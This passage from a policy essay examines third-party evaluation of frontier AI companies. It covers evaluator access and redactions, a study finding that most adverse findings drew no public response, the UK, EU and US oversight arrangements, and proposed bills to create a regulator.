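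Cotra's proposal also addresses worries about independence better than any checklist, because readers who can see the evidence don't need to know about an evaluator's personal ties. But this works only if the company releases the evidence. Anthropic's redactions removed most of what readers would have needed to judge METR's estimate, which also made it much harder for them to judge METR itself.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that outside access produces useful results. When Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's study of Anthropic would be difficult to repeat because it relied on confidential data and interviews.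 A capability test with registered tasks and a fixed pass mark would be much easier to repeat.

### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An evaluator can publish correct findings that change nothing. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had responded to such findings. They collected 449 reports released since March 2023 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

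Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 in some way, but only one case led to binding action.

The true share of neglected findings is probably lower than 86%, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. A measure such as a new safeguard or a change to the model counted as a response only if a public statement linked it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed the problem within a week would count as not having responded.

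If an evaluator showed that a model reported as below a threshold had in fact crossed it, the developer could add safeguards without correcting its original "no". That would make the model safer but leave the forecasting record wrong, because anyone who scored the developer's forecasts from its system cards would still use the original answer.

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, for companies' responses, and for checking that companies have kept their commitments. A simple version for forecasts would require a developer to respond within a fixed period to any outside finding that contradicts one of its threshold decisions, either by changing the decision or by explaining why it stands.

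### Auditors and regulators

Public bodies could have more authority than evaluators invited by companies, but few have it yet. The UK AI Security Institute tests models with developers' cooperation and cannot overrule a company's decision about a threshold. The European Commission can in effect overrule such a decision by restricting a model's sale, although under the European Code companies place their own models in risk tiers, with evidence from outside evaluators.

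In the United States, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work before the standards they should audit against are settled. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies hire the auditors. OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as part of how it meets the Accord, which suggests a company may be able to satisfy the Accord without giving up control of any decision.

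*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals before Congress, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

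| Arrangement | Position in early December 2026 | Can an outsider overrule the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Under way or about to start | No, but they can publish their disagreement, subject to redactions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models with developers' cooperation | No |
| European Commission | Enforcement powers since August | Yes, on access to the European market |
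| Auditors under the White House Accord | Due by 31 December | No, because the commitments are voluntary |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposed | Yes, by blocking a dangerous model |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving evaluators both the access METR has at Anthropic and the authority of a bank supervisor. Its evaluators would not depend on the company's goodwill to be invited back, which answers the objection Bak-Coleman and Gyges share.

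Even so, a regulator's decision to approve or block a model would not show whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. The regulator might approve a model that had crossed a biology threshold because its safeguards were good, or block one that had not because the company's security was poor. To make the regulator resolve the developer's forecast, a law would also have to require it to publish a finding on the threshold itself, in the wording that applied when the forecast was made.
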